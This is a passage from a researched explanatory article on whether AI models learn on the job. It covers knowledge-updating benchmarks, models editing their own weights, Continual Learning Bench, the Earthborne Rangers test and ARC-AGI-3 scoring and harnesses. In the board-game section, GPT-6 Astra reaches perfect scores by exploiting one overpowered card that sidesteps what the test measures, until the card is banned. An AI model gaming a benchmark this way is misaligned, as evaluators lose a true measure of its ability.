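*Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (Zheng, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses an invented but consistent future instead. Its benchmark, ParallelEvents, contains 41 sets of linked events from 2030 to 2035, such as elections, typhoons and a World Cup. People checked every invented entity and corrected about a third of them, for instance so that a typhoon's wind speed fits the damage it does. Some questions require a single fact, some require a chain of about three, and others are about consequences not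 stated directly in any fact.

Their training method, Synapse, has a large model write news articles and practice questions about the new facts. To learn these facts, a smaller model trains first on the articles and then on pairs of answers, one to prefer and one to avoid. The answers to avoid are outdated, made up or needlessly evasive. Other pairs teach the model to admit when it doesn't know. Half of the material in the second stage is general, so that the model also practices its old skills.

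After learning 542 facts, the three models that Zheng and colleagues tested answered between 65% and 79% of the questions correctly. Each beat the strongest method that placed the facts in the context window instead. The advantage came from the harder questions, especially those about consequences. On questions about single facts, models with the information in context did better, answering about 91% correctly. Most of the questions on which Synapse lost to the best of these methods required a number, such as the exact wind speed of a typhoon. Like people, the trained models retained the gist better than the figures. Giving them ten retrieved facts with each question removed this weakness.

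However, Synapse is far from learning from a single exposure. For the 542 facts, the large model wrote 210 articles totaling 235,196 words, and 28,044 practice items. That is about 430 words and 50 items per fact, plus an equal number of general items to prevent forgetting. To teach a model about the sesame allergy this way, a company would have to expand one sentence into a similar amount of material. It would also have to keep the result separate for each user, or the model might start leaving sesame oil out of recipes for people without the allergy.

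The general items were necessary. In a separate trial with 100 altered facts, a model trained only on those facts correctly answered 76% of new questions about them, but its accuracy on related, unchanged facts fell from 54% to 10%. When Zheng and colleagues added practice on unchanged facts, that accuracy recovered to 52%. Even with rehearsal, models that had learned the 542 events lost a little general knowledge. The Llama model, for example, dropped from 33.0% to 31.1% on a test of facts about well-known and obscure subjects.

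### Editing the weights by hand

Experiments in November 2026 raised another possibility, that a capable model could work out which weights to change and write in the new values itself, without training. At MIT, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra access to the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that tended to repeat itself until it hit its length limit. *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026), a Russian news report, describes how Astra traced the fault to two layers and changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. The small model's score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, mainly because the share of answers that hit the limit fell from 93% to 33.1%.

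Weeks later, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) described an experiment in which a version of Qwen3.5 with 27 billion weights edited itself. The model studied its own mistakes, changed its weights and checked the results on practice problems. Its best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. It undid its edit in five of the first eight sessions. It could also partly repair a copy of itself in which the researchers had replaced a block of weights with noise. The two middle-sized models in the same family damaged themselves with their edits, and the smallest changed nothing.

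Both experiments mostly repaired a fault instead of adding knowledge. Before its best edit, the 27-billion-weight model had answered one problem by repeating a sentence 549 times. *Self-WSP* (2026) cautions that when a model fails mainly through repetition, even random changes to its weights can help. The MIT group also tried its method on Gemma 3 270M, which rarely got stuck in loops. The model did not improve significantly at mathematics, because its ordinary errors in arithmetic and algebra had no single location to fix. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher who was not involved, told Hindustan Times that Astra could probably do this only because it had trained on earlier experiments in which people did the same.

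Fixing a loop is also easier than storing the allergy. A loop appears in many answers, so the editor can test each change on hundreds of problems, but the user mentioned the sesame allergy only once. An edit that stored it would have to keep tahini and sesame oil out of this user's recipes without changing anyone else's, and still work after the next edit. Neither group tried to add a fact of this kind.

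## Whether models improve with practice

An AI assistant can remember to leave sesame oil out of a recipe without becoming a better cook. An accountant who joins a new firm usually remembers details and gets better at the job. She soon learns where the invoices are and which supplier tends to bill twice, and six months later she does the same work in half the time.

### How to measure improvement

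A high score is weak evidence of learning, because the system may have been good at the task from the start. A rising score is better evidence, but the later problems may have been easier. Researchers can rule out both explanations by running the same system twice on the same problems. In one run, the system keeps its earlier experience, as notes, a long conversation or changed weights. In the other, the evaluator resets it before each problem. The difference between the two scores is the gain:

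gain on a problem = score with earlier experience − score without it

Asawa (2026) explains in *Beyond Static Intelligence* that the gain on the fifth problem measures how much the first four helped. The gain is the system's score on the fifth problem after working on the first four, minus its score without that experience. The problem's difficulty for the system lowers both scores, so the subtraction removes it. The gain is negative if the earlier experience hurt performance.

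The measure works only if the problems have something in common. Asawa gives the counterexample of a series of questions from a mathematics competition. Solving the first may not help with the second, so even an excellent learner could have a gain of zero.

### Continual Learning Bench

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, June 2026) applied the measure to 301 problems in six series. Each series has its own hidden structure, which a system can discover only by working through the problems because general training does not supply it. Two or three experts in each field checked that the work was realistic and that experience should help.

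| Series | Problems | What a system could discover |
|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 90 | which channels exist, including those silent at the moment |
| Fixing software bugs | 19 | how two software projects are laid out and tested |
| Patient survival | 20 | which traits predict survival across five studies, each with a biased sample |
| Database questions | 40 | what the obscure table and column names mean |
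| Poker | 120 | the fixed habits of three types of opponent |
| Furniture sales | 12 | steady growth rates for groups of products and cities |

The database series resembles the accountant's first weeks. A system answers questions about a large collection of product reviews without being told how the data is laid out. The price column, "prc", holds cents for electronics but dollars for everything else. The system may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and a correct answer scores the fraction of those queries left unused. A correct answer after three queries scores 0.8, and a wrong answer scores 0. After question 20, the researchers change the database, for example by adding a second price column for electronics and leaving the outdated one in place. The system then has to abandon some of what it has learned and keep the rest.

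Asawa and colleagues compared several ways of carrying experience forward. The simplest, in-context learning, keeps the whole conversation, including all earlier problems, in the context window. In a notepad system, the model keeps its own notes. Mem0 automatically extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant at each step, while ACE updates a "playbook" of lessons after each problem. The programming harnesses Claude Code and Codex keep one long conversation and compact it as it grows. None of these methods changes the model's weights.

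Snorkel AI, a company that helped to create the benchmark, maintains its leaderboard. These are some of the results that Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* listed in late November:

| How the system keeps experience | Model | Reward | Gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.6% | 24.1% | $30 |
| Whole conversation | GPT-5.4 | 18.9% | 18.9% | $18 |
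| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.5% | 24.1% | $39 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 14.8% | 22.4% | $18 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.2% | 18.2% | $32 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 10.4% | 15.6% | $14 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 6.6% | 7.7% | $63 |

### What reward and gain mean in the top row

Gain and reward are both percentages of the distance from a baseline score to a perfect score. For gain, the baseline is the same system's score without its earlier experience. For reward, it is always GPT-5.4's score without earlier experience, so readers can compare all the systems on one scale.

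In the paper's database series, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.375 out of 1 per question when it could draw on its earlier experience through the whole conversation, and 0.163 without that experience. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.138 without earlier experience.

- Gain: (0.375 − 0.163) ÷ (1 − 0.163) = 25.3%
- Reward: (0.375 − 0.138) ÷ (1 − 0.138) = 27.5%

With experience, Sonnet therefore closed about a quarter of the gap between its starting level and perfect performance. The leaderboard figures are averages of such percentages over all six series. Sonnet's overall gain is higher than its overall reward because it started lower than GPT-5.4 in three of the other series. The two figures are equal in the second row of the table because GPT-5.4's own starting level is the reference point.

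### Plain memory against memory systems

Asawa and colleagues concluded that plain in-context learning outperforms systems built to manage memory. The leaderboard supports this for reward, and ACE cost the most and learned little. The results for gain are less clear. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 had a larger gain (22.4%) than plain in-context learning (18.9%) at about the same cost. The estimates are also very uncertain. The paper's 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.4's gain with the whole conversation runs from about 11% to 29%, which includes the gains of most of the other systems.

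Keeping the whole conversation gets more expensive and less reliable as it grows. Asawa said that these series may have been too short to show those limits. The longest has 120 problems, far fewer than an office worker faces in a year.

Keeping notes sometimes made performance much worse. In the poker series, Sonnet with a notepad won 115 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand) over 120 hands. When the researchers reset it before every hand, it won 317. The opponents follow fixed rules, and two of the three types return later in the series, so good notes should have increased its winnings.

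Learning was clearest in furniture sales and radio monitoring. Even the top-ranked system gained little in poker, bug fixing and patient survival. The experts judged the pattern in the survival studies learnable, but no system learned it. Snorkel AI is still working on human scores for some of the series, so nobody yet knows whether a person would gain 25% or 80%.

### Two ways of learning badly

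In the furniture series, one system had to forecast New York's demand for a king-size bed frame. Its only feedback was a single score for 75 forecasts, which gave no indication that the bed frame forecast was at fault. After a score of 0.945, it concluded that its last bed frame forecast had been too high and predicted almost flat sales, from 230 in 2035 to 228 in 2039. The next score was 0.936. It then concluded that it had gone too low and forecast growth of about 16% a year, reaching 580 in 2040. A person who saw both results might have chosen a forecast somewhere in between. The system's error was to draw a confident conclusion from so little evidence, twice, in opposite directions.

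The second failure occurred on the fifteenth of 20 studies in the survival series, when the system had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients. The current study did not record the traits that defined 28 of these groups, but earlier studies had, and the system had relevant notes. It decided that the 28 groups came from a different study design and "don't apply here", and it gave the same three survival figures for all of them. Its score was close to zero.

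In this second failure, the system had the information in its notes but did not recognize that an old lesson applied to a problem that looked different, so better storage would not have prevented it. Many systems in the database series had a related problem. They formed a wrong belief early and kept it even when feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

### Learning new things without losing old ones

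Researchers call the ability to learn new things plasticity and the ability to retain old ones stability. *From a Prompt to Repertoires* (2026) defines both for a model whose weights stay fixed while its instructions or notes change. Plasticity is how much an update improves performance on the current task, and stability is the average change in performance on earlier tasks.

In catastrophic forgetting, a model loses earlier learning as its weights change. Writing a new note to external memory does not erase an old one, but Hu, Long and Wang (2026) showed that old and new experiences still compete for retrieval because the context window has limited room.

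Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) studied the same tension in *AGENTCL* by controlling what a system could reuse. In one kind of task series, they made sure that parts of earlier solutions, evidence or methods would be useful in later tasks. The other kind had no such guarantee. They ran both with programming, online research, and language and reasoning tasks, using systems that store their experience outside the weights.

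Memory designs differed clearly in how well they picked up new things on the controlled series, but hardly at all on the ordinary series. When reuse was not guaranteed, or when Shu and colleagues tested the systems on held-out tasks, the gains were often small and memory sometimes made results worse. A benchmark that uses only well-matched tasks may therefore overstate how much a memory system helps, because real work mixes tasks where earlier lessons apply with tasks where they mislead. Shu and colleagues' own method, MemProbe, filters out unreliable experiences before storage.

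Another remedy is to keep lessons from different kinds of task separate. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026), a system repaired computer code over 12 rounds, in which several families of task recurred. Lessons from one family damaged its work on others. When the system retrieved only lessons from the same family, average performance rose from 0.713 to 0.816, with the lessons themselves unchanged. In 27 further trials with the tasks in random order, separated memory beat shared memory by 0.063 and beat a system that never updated its memory by 0.055, so sharing memory was slightly worse than never updating it. The method depends on knowing which family a task belongs to, which is easier in a benchmark than in office work.

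In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang (2026) tested software that repeatedly improves an AI agent's setup. The improvements built on each other only when the process included checks that earlier gains remained.

In September, *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026) reported a more favorable result for managed memory. Its system checks lessons against the environment before saving them, for example by running a query to confirm how two tables are linked. On a Continual Learning Bench task that changes partway through, this raised the reward from 20.0 to 22.6 compared with notes based only on past attempts, and lowered average queries from 5.6 to 4.7. It processed 1.69 million tokens, compared with 5.42 million when the whole history was kept. In one example, the system without memory failed after seven queries, while the one with checked notes succeeded in two. The summer's finding that memory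 systems do worse therefore applies to the designs tested then, not to managed memory in general.

### Practice at a board game

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests whether models get better at *Earthborne Rangers*, a card-based board game about wilderness exploration. Epoch chose the game because it needs little spatial reasoning and because few people write about it, so models are unlikely to have learned good strategies in training. A player builds a deck of 24 cards and pursues up to 21 objectives over five in-game days. An experienced person takes two to four hours to complete one playthrough.

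In the test, called EBR-bench, a model normally plays the game ten times. The first eight playthroughs are for learning, and the model knows that only the last two count. Its score is the better of those two. The model can read the rules and keep notes. The notes are its only deliberate way to preserve details when the harness compacts the conversation.

The first results, reported in July in Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), showed almost no improvement, even over 30 playthroughs. The main problem was "fatigue", which removes cards from the player's deck. The day ends when the deck runs out. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round, and a player choosing at random takes 3.5. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both took 2.1, so they got about half as many rounds per day as the expert.

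The models also experimented too little. Players can choose from 32 basic types of deck, and the best may be worth twice as many points as the worst, but the models kept using the same few. Even a strategy guide written by an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, though Epoch later found that a guide with more specific steps helped more. Since the models did better when someone else supplied the lessons, part of their difficulty was working out what to write down.

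Generality Labs, an outside auditor that Epoch hired, praised the game but thought the setup might hide some of the models' ability to learn. The models filled their notes with anecdotes instead of strategy and left contradictions in them. Epoch declined to make the models tidy their notes because it thought a capable learner should do that without being told. That is reasonable for testing a model that has to work alone, but it means that models might score higher with a better harness.

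Epoch then added a gain measure, which compares a model's score after eight practice playthroughs with its score in a separate run where it gets only two playthroughs and has to do its best from the start. As of the July audit, the difference was zero or negative.

By October, the July headline no longer held for the best models. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from practice in one setting, and that other leading models gained two to three. More capable models took better notes and gained more.

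GPT-6 Astra changed the scores even more. According to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page about one of the benchmark's creators, Astra got a perfect score on over half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The best human participant had used the same card, and earlier models had played it without discovering its full potential. Epoch banned the card in September because it let players avoid the fatigue and travel problems that the test was supposed to measure. Finding such a trick can be a form of learning, but we can't tell from a perfect final score whether the model worked it out through practice or saw it on first reading the cards.

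Epoch now finds that the new generation of models scores above the median human on average and occasionally matches the best human. The comparison group was small. Epoch recruited 15 people with varied experience of the game from its staff's personal and professional networks, and two dropped out. The other 13 played under nearly the same conditions as the models, for $30 an hour plus a bonus for high scores.

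Whether the models learn as fast as these people is less certain. Epoch measures people's improvement by subtracting the score of their first two playthroughs from the score of their last two, because people can't forget their practice and start again. The participants knew that the early games did not count, which may have lowered their first scores and exaggerated their improvement. A gain of five objectives out of 21 is substantial for a model, but it can't be compared exactly with the human gain.

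The gains also depend on the harness. In August, Epoch found that changing when the harness compacts the conversation moved GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points, or nearly three objectives. That is as much as most leading models gain from practice.

Other tests give similar but less detailed results. *ContinualSkillBench* gives agents 100 connected tasks in each of five fields and finds that working through them in order generally helps, though the benefit varies widely by model and field. In Anthropic's *Slay the Spire* comparison, Claude Fable 5 gained more from persistent notes than Opus 4.8 did and reached the final act three times as often. Continual Learning Bench cannot yet confirm the trend because its leaderboard in late November had no results for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable or Gemini 4. The newest model on it was Claude Opus 4.7, from April.

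### Whether retraining can replace learning on the job

Developers release a new model every few months, trained on newer data and more kinds of tasks. Arguably, the series of models learns even if no single model does, just as a profession improves even though its members forget things and retire. On this view, a company that needs a better assistant could wait for the next model.

There is good evidence that each new generation of models improves on the last. In the July tests, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 played *Earthborne Rangers* better than GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had, entirely because they started at a higher level. Progress at *Slay the Spire* was even faster. Epoch AI reported in October that models had gone from barely winning months earlier to winning over 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. For skills that many customers want, such as programming or building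 spreadsheets, users may care little whether a model improved through its own practice or through its developer's training.

Retraining is a poor substitute when the knowledge is specific to one workplace. Facts such as that one firm's database stores the price of electronics in cents, or that its largest client wants reports without charts, don't appear in public text. The hidden structures in Continual Learning Bench are of this kind. Businesses often forbid developers to train on their data. Even with permission, a developer would have little reason to train a model for everyone on one firm's habits, and a competitor might learn them from the model.

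Retraining is also slow. GPT-6 Astra's knowledge was four months old at release, whereas a new employee who learns that the database has changed will write different queries the next day.

Improvement also depends on what developers choose to train models on. Epoch thinks that focused training could plausibly improve play at *Earthborne Rangers* and similar games, but that AI companies have not made this a priority. The same must be true of many small jobs that no developer has thought of.

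Some researchers instead want to train models while they are deployed. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) propose continual learning as a service, in which deployed agents adapt using their own accumulated experience. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) likewise describes notes as the fast half of learning, with the slow half, which would turn experience into durable knowledge, still missing. The paper acknowledges unsolved problems with this approach, including how to tell whether such training has taught a model a general lesson or only made it memorize examples.

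Retraining and learning on the job can also support each other. Gains on EBR-bench rose between July and October because the models were newer, not because they had longer to practice, so developers seem to have improved the models' ability to learn as well as their starting level. A new model can also use the notes its predecessor left. If a firm's assistant has recorded that electronics prices are in cents, the next model can read that note on its first day and may make better use of it than the model that wrote it.

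## How fast models adapt to unfamiliar environments

Notes from an earlier model don't help in an environment that neither model has seen. The new model has to work out the rules by trying things, as the woman at the ticket machine did. ARC-AGI-3, a test released in March 2026, measures this kind of adaptation with small video games that come without instructions. It comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, and follows his definition of intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. The score therefore depends on both whether a player wins and how few moves it needs.

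### Games with no stated rules or goal

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. No instructions explain what the colored shapes represent, what the keys do or how to win. In a game code-named cd82, for example, one key turns a bucket and another dips it in paint, and the player has to reproduce a pattern shown in the top left corner.

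According to the foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games rely only on very basic knowledge: objects persist and collide, shapes have an inside and an outside, things fall and bounce, and some things pursue goals. The games contain no words, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers accepted a level after the tutorial only if random moves would solve it at most once in 10,000 attempts.

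The set has 135 games, and anyone can play 25 of them. The foundation keeps the other 110 private, half for testing commercial models and half for a competition. It made the private games harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

To find games that people could solve, the foundation tested 414 candidates on 486 members of the public in San Francisco. Each person could attempt a game only once, normally for up to 20 minutes. A game qualified only if at least two of the roughly ten people who tried it finished every level.

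The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, which is true but does not mean that every person can solve every game. In the public-game results in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, all ten people who tried r11l finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35. Across all the public games, 145 of 342 plays (42%) ended with the whole game solved. In *momom2's shortform*, the forum commenter momom2 complains that the design guarantees high human scores. That is a fair criticism of the 100% claim, but it does not explain the first models' low scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) puts the average human tester at 48% on the public games, while the best model in March scored 0.5% on private games.

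### How the scoring works

For each level that a player completes, the score is

(baseline actions ÷ player's actions)², up to a maximum of 115%

Suppose the baseline for a level is 10 actions. A player who needs 10 actions scores 100%, one who needs 20 scores (10/20)² = 25%, and one who needs 100 scores (10/100)² = 1%. Without the square, the player who needed 20 would score 50%, which the foundation considered too generous to trial and error. In official runs, an AI system that needed 100 actions would score zero instead of 1%, because the foundation stops a run on a level at five times the human median.

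Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first makes up 1/15 of the score and the fifth 5/15. A player that completes only the first three can score at most 6/15, or 40%, however quickly it finishes them. The overall score is the average over all the games.

The baseline is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed the level, or the higher of the two middle counts if the number of people is even. Until April 14, 2026, the baseline was the second-lowest count, and no level could score above 100%. The foundation changed both rules because one lucky player could set an unreachable standard, and because a player who beat the baseline on every level but one still finished below 100%. The change raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

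ARC Prize's later comparisons use "the median tested human", which it describes as the median number of actions among people who completed a level. This can differ slightly from the scoring baseline if the number of finishers is even. Both figures exclude people who gave up. A model that beats the median on a level takes fewer actions than a typical person who solved it, but many testers never solved it.

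### From under 1% to 30%

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.40% and GPT-5.4 with 0.20%. At the time, Chollet said any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*.

Two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, did no better, scoring 0.43% and 0.18% respectively. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and records of the models' reasoning to find out why.

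The most common failure was identifying what an action did without working out what it was for. In the paint game, Opus had identified the key that turned the bucket by its fourth step and the key that dipped the paint by its sixth, but it never combined them into a plan to turn the bucket, dip it and copy the pattern.

Models also mistook the games for ones from their training data. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as *Breakout*, in which a player bounces a ball off a paddle. Across the replays, the models tried to play *Tetris*, *Frogger*, *Pong* and many others, and used up their moves testing rules that did not apply.

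In other cases a model won a level with a wrong theory of how the game worked. Opus finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions on the theory that clicking teleported its character. That level could still be won this way, but the next one required the player to match shapes and push them. Opus kept clicking on the targets because its early success had made the false theory look confirmed.

GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in early July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% two weeks later. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 solved five games that no model had solved before, four of them at or above human level. The model turned puzzles into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections. ARC Prize attributed the improvement to better logical reasoning.

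However, Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public and might have trained it on similar puzzles. Results on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games, give some support to this suspicion but cannot confirm it. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules before its first move in a game with common mechanics, but scored below Opus 4.8 in one that combined rules in a less familiar way.

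### A model that forgot its own thoughts

OpenAI had a different explanation for GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. The model reasons privately before it gives a visible reply, but ARC Prize's harness discarded that reasoning after every action and kept only the moves and the brief replies that went with them. When this history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. Sol therefore had to work out the game again at every turn, without the reasoning behind its earlier moves.

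OpenAI changed two settings so that Sol kept its private reasoning from one move to the next and the software summarized a long history instead of cutting off the beginning. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. It spent less time on each action because it no longer had to reinterpret the whole game.

Chollet accepted settings of this kind. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he distinguishes them from harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, which he considers off limits. The foundation had a good reason for this rule, because researchers had built a harness around a few public games that raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of the game tr87. Much of the skill behind that score had come from the people who wrote the harness. In bp35, Opus 4.6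 scored zero with or without it.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it in two ways. The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The "provider adapter" also preserves the model's private reasoning and summarizes long histories, as OpenAI had recommended. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter.

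The best results of the year's leading models show the same split, wherever both scores are available:

| Model | When tested in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | – |
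| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The last three rows use the results the foundation announced on December 4, as reported in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to score 100%. Fable 5.2 had the best score with the standard harness. ARC Prize's *Results* also lists a score of 97.72% for Fable 5.2. The page does not name the harness, but its scores for Argon and GPT-6.2 match the ones they got with an adapter, so Fable 5.2 probably used an adapter for this score too.

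Many other current models do badly. The same page lists Grok 4.7 at 10.05% in September, and a DeepSeek model at 5.81% and Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82% in October. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the older ARC-AGI-2, which uses static puzzles, but only 2.55% on the games. Only the strongest models and their close relatives adapt this quickly, and a good score on static puzzles does not guarantee that a model can.

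### How Astra worked out the games

Astra wrote itself notes in a shorthand it made up for each game. In one note it recorded its position as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". In another it planned the order in which to lengthen and shorten colored bars. It also recorded which cell on the screen to click for each operation. Earlier models had done something similar, but ARC Prize found Astra's notes unusually precise and compact.

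Such notes can save moves. Once a player has written down that a certain click makes a bar one cell longer, it can predict the effect of five clicks without making them. After using a few actions to learn the rule, it can do the rest of the search by reasoning. If a prediction turns out wrong, it knows which rule to revise. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 often observed the effect of an action correctly but failed to turn it into a rule they could plan with.

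A set of rules like this is a world model even by LeCun's strict definition, and it is good evidence against the claim that a language model cannot form one for a place it has never seen. It does not answer his technical argument about continuous, noisy scenes, because a game with 4,096 cells and exact rules is far easier to represent in symbols than a kitchen is.

ARC Prize also tested Astra with a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it run code. In a maze game, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat and moving patrols, and later wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened. The human testers could not run code or even use a notepad, so their results are not directly comparable with this run.

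The comparison with people uses the provider adapter without the code tools. Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and on average it used 51.7% fewer per level. ARC Prize found that a leading model tends either to miss how a game works or to understand it and then play about as efficiently as a person. It had expected that models would eventually solve the games but would still need many more actions than people, because of much more trial and error.

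### What the gap between the harnesses shows

Astra's weights were the same in both tests, so the 37-point difference in its scores came from what the software kept between moves. Reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long the model thinks, mattered much less with the adapter. Astra scored at least 96.7% at every setting, even with reasoning turned off. With the standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%.

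Oddly, with the standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning turned off but only 17.5% at low reasoning effort. ARC Prize does not explain why. Perhaps with reasoning off, the model works through the problem in its visible reply, which the harness keeps, while at low effort it does the useful part of that work in private reasoning, which the harness deletes.

On the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. This is a very large improvement in two months, and a better harness cannot account for it. OpenAI's announcement led many outlets to compare Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, but that higher score came from a different harness, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out in correcting TNW's earlier coverage.

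The fairer score depends on what the reader wants to know. The human testers could remember what they had just been thinking, so the adapter puts the model in a position more like theirs. A person who forgot every thought she hadn't written down would also need many more moves. The standard harness tests whether a model can choose what to write down, which the foundation believes a future AGI should be able to do. Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-6.2 Astra with that harness suggests that this skill varies among models that all do nearly perfectly with more support. Astra's best score reflects the combined performance of the model and its adapter.

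Better record keeping also helps. Alexis Fox and colleagues won the ARC-AGI-3 competition's best paper prize by giving a model its complete history in a game and letting it search that history with code. The competition's winning entry, from Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%. Its developers could prepare it specifically for these games, so its score is weaker evidence of general adaptation than a similar score from a general-purpose model. The $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed.

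### Why the organizers do not call it general intelligence

ARC Prize called Astra's result a major milestone and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but did not call Astra an AGI. Mike Knoop, the foundation's other co-founder, said evidence of AGI was still lacking. When it launched the test, the foundation had warned that a perfect score would not prove AGI, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

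The games cover a small part of that. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, every level has a definite end, and the player needs only a few controls. None of this is true of a workplace, where a manager may change her mind about what she wants and identical emails may get different replies.

The foundation is now preparing a harder test. In its technical report, it describes the gap between AI and people as a moving target and says that each version measures what remains. This is a sensible way to direct research, but it means that no single ARC-AGI test can settle whether a system is generally intelligent. Passing one shows only that the system has closed the gap the test's designers had in mind. Chollet's remark at the launch still holds because it was about progress toward general intelligence, not about having reached it.

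### Games that need sight or quick reactions

An ARC-AGI-3 game stands still between moves, so a model can think for a second or an hour, and its thinking does not count as an action. The model also does not need vision, because it received each frame as text, cell by cell, while people saw a colored picture. The designers chose this setup to test reasoning instead of eyesight and reflexes.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished the commercial video game *Pokémon FireRed* using only images of the screen. Claude Fable 5 had also done so. But many guides to *Pokémon* exist, so the game tests whether a model can see and persist over many hours more than whether it can adapt to something new.

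A better case is *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after Sol's knowledge cutoff. Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, showed Sol operating the game through a computer and beating a daily challenge, which has random conditions. The sequel's details were new to the model, though it would have known the first *Slay the Spire* well. Sol also solved the first stages of *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which the player changes the rules by pushing words around.

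Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a system that starts a game without memories or tools made for that game. It writes its own memories, reusable skills and instructions as it plays, without ever resetting to the start. In *Pokémon Red* and *Pokémon Emerald*, it reached early to middle milestones, well short of finishing, but it played without the game-specific help that other harnesses often provide.

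All these games mostly wait for the player. In 2025 Alex Zhang and colleagues tested models on VideoGameBench, a set of popular 1990s games that kept running while a model was thinking. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 0.48% of the set. It completed 1.6% of a lighter version that paused while it thought, so slow thinking was only part of the problem. Those models are several generations old, so their results are weak evidence of what Astra could do. But delay is still a problem. Even after Robocurve had improved the controls, Astra took a median of 4 minutes to stand three bottles upright with robot arms, which is longer than a person has at a ticket machine with a queue behind them.

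Open-ended games such as *Minecraft* pose a different challenge, because players can build a house, explore or trade, and have to decide what is worth doing. ARC-AGI-3 does not test this, because its goal is hidden but fixed, and a player who finds it knows what to do next. *Pokémon* and *Slay the Spire* do not test it either, because both have an ending to aim for.

### Who learns more efficiently?

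Astra now learns these games in fewer actions than most people who solve them, but at a much higher price. ARC Prize paid its testers $115 for a session of about nine games, or roughly $13 a game before bonuses. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each. ARC Prize also estimated that the energy a person's brain uses on one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent at electricity prices. That comparison is a little unfair because Astra's price covers hardware and OpenAI's profit as well as power, but the gap is very large.

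The harder dispute is about what a model learned before the game began. Chollet's own formula accounts for prior knowledge, but the ARC-AGI-3 score counts only actions in the game. A model trained on thousands of similar games would need few actions and would look like a fast learner. By Patel's count, models take in far more words than people ever do, so Astra's result may show only what a system can do after an enormous amount of training.

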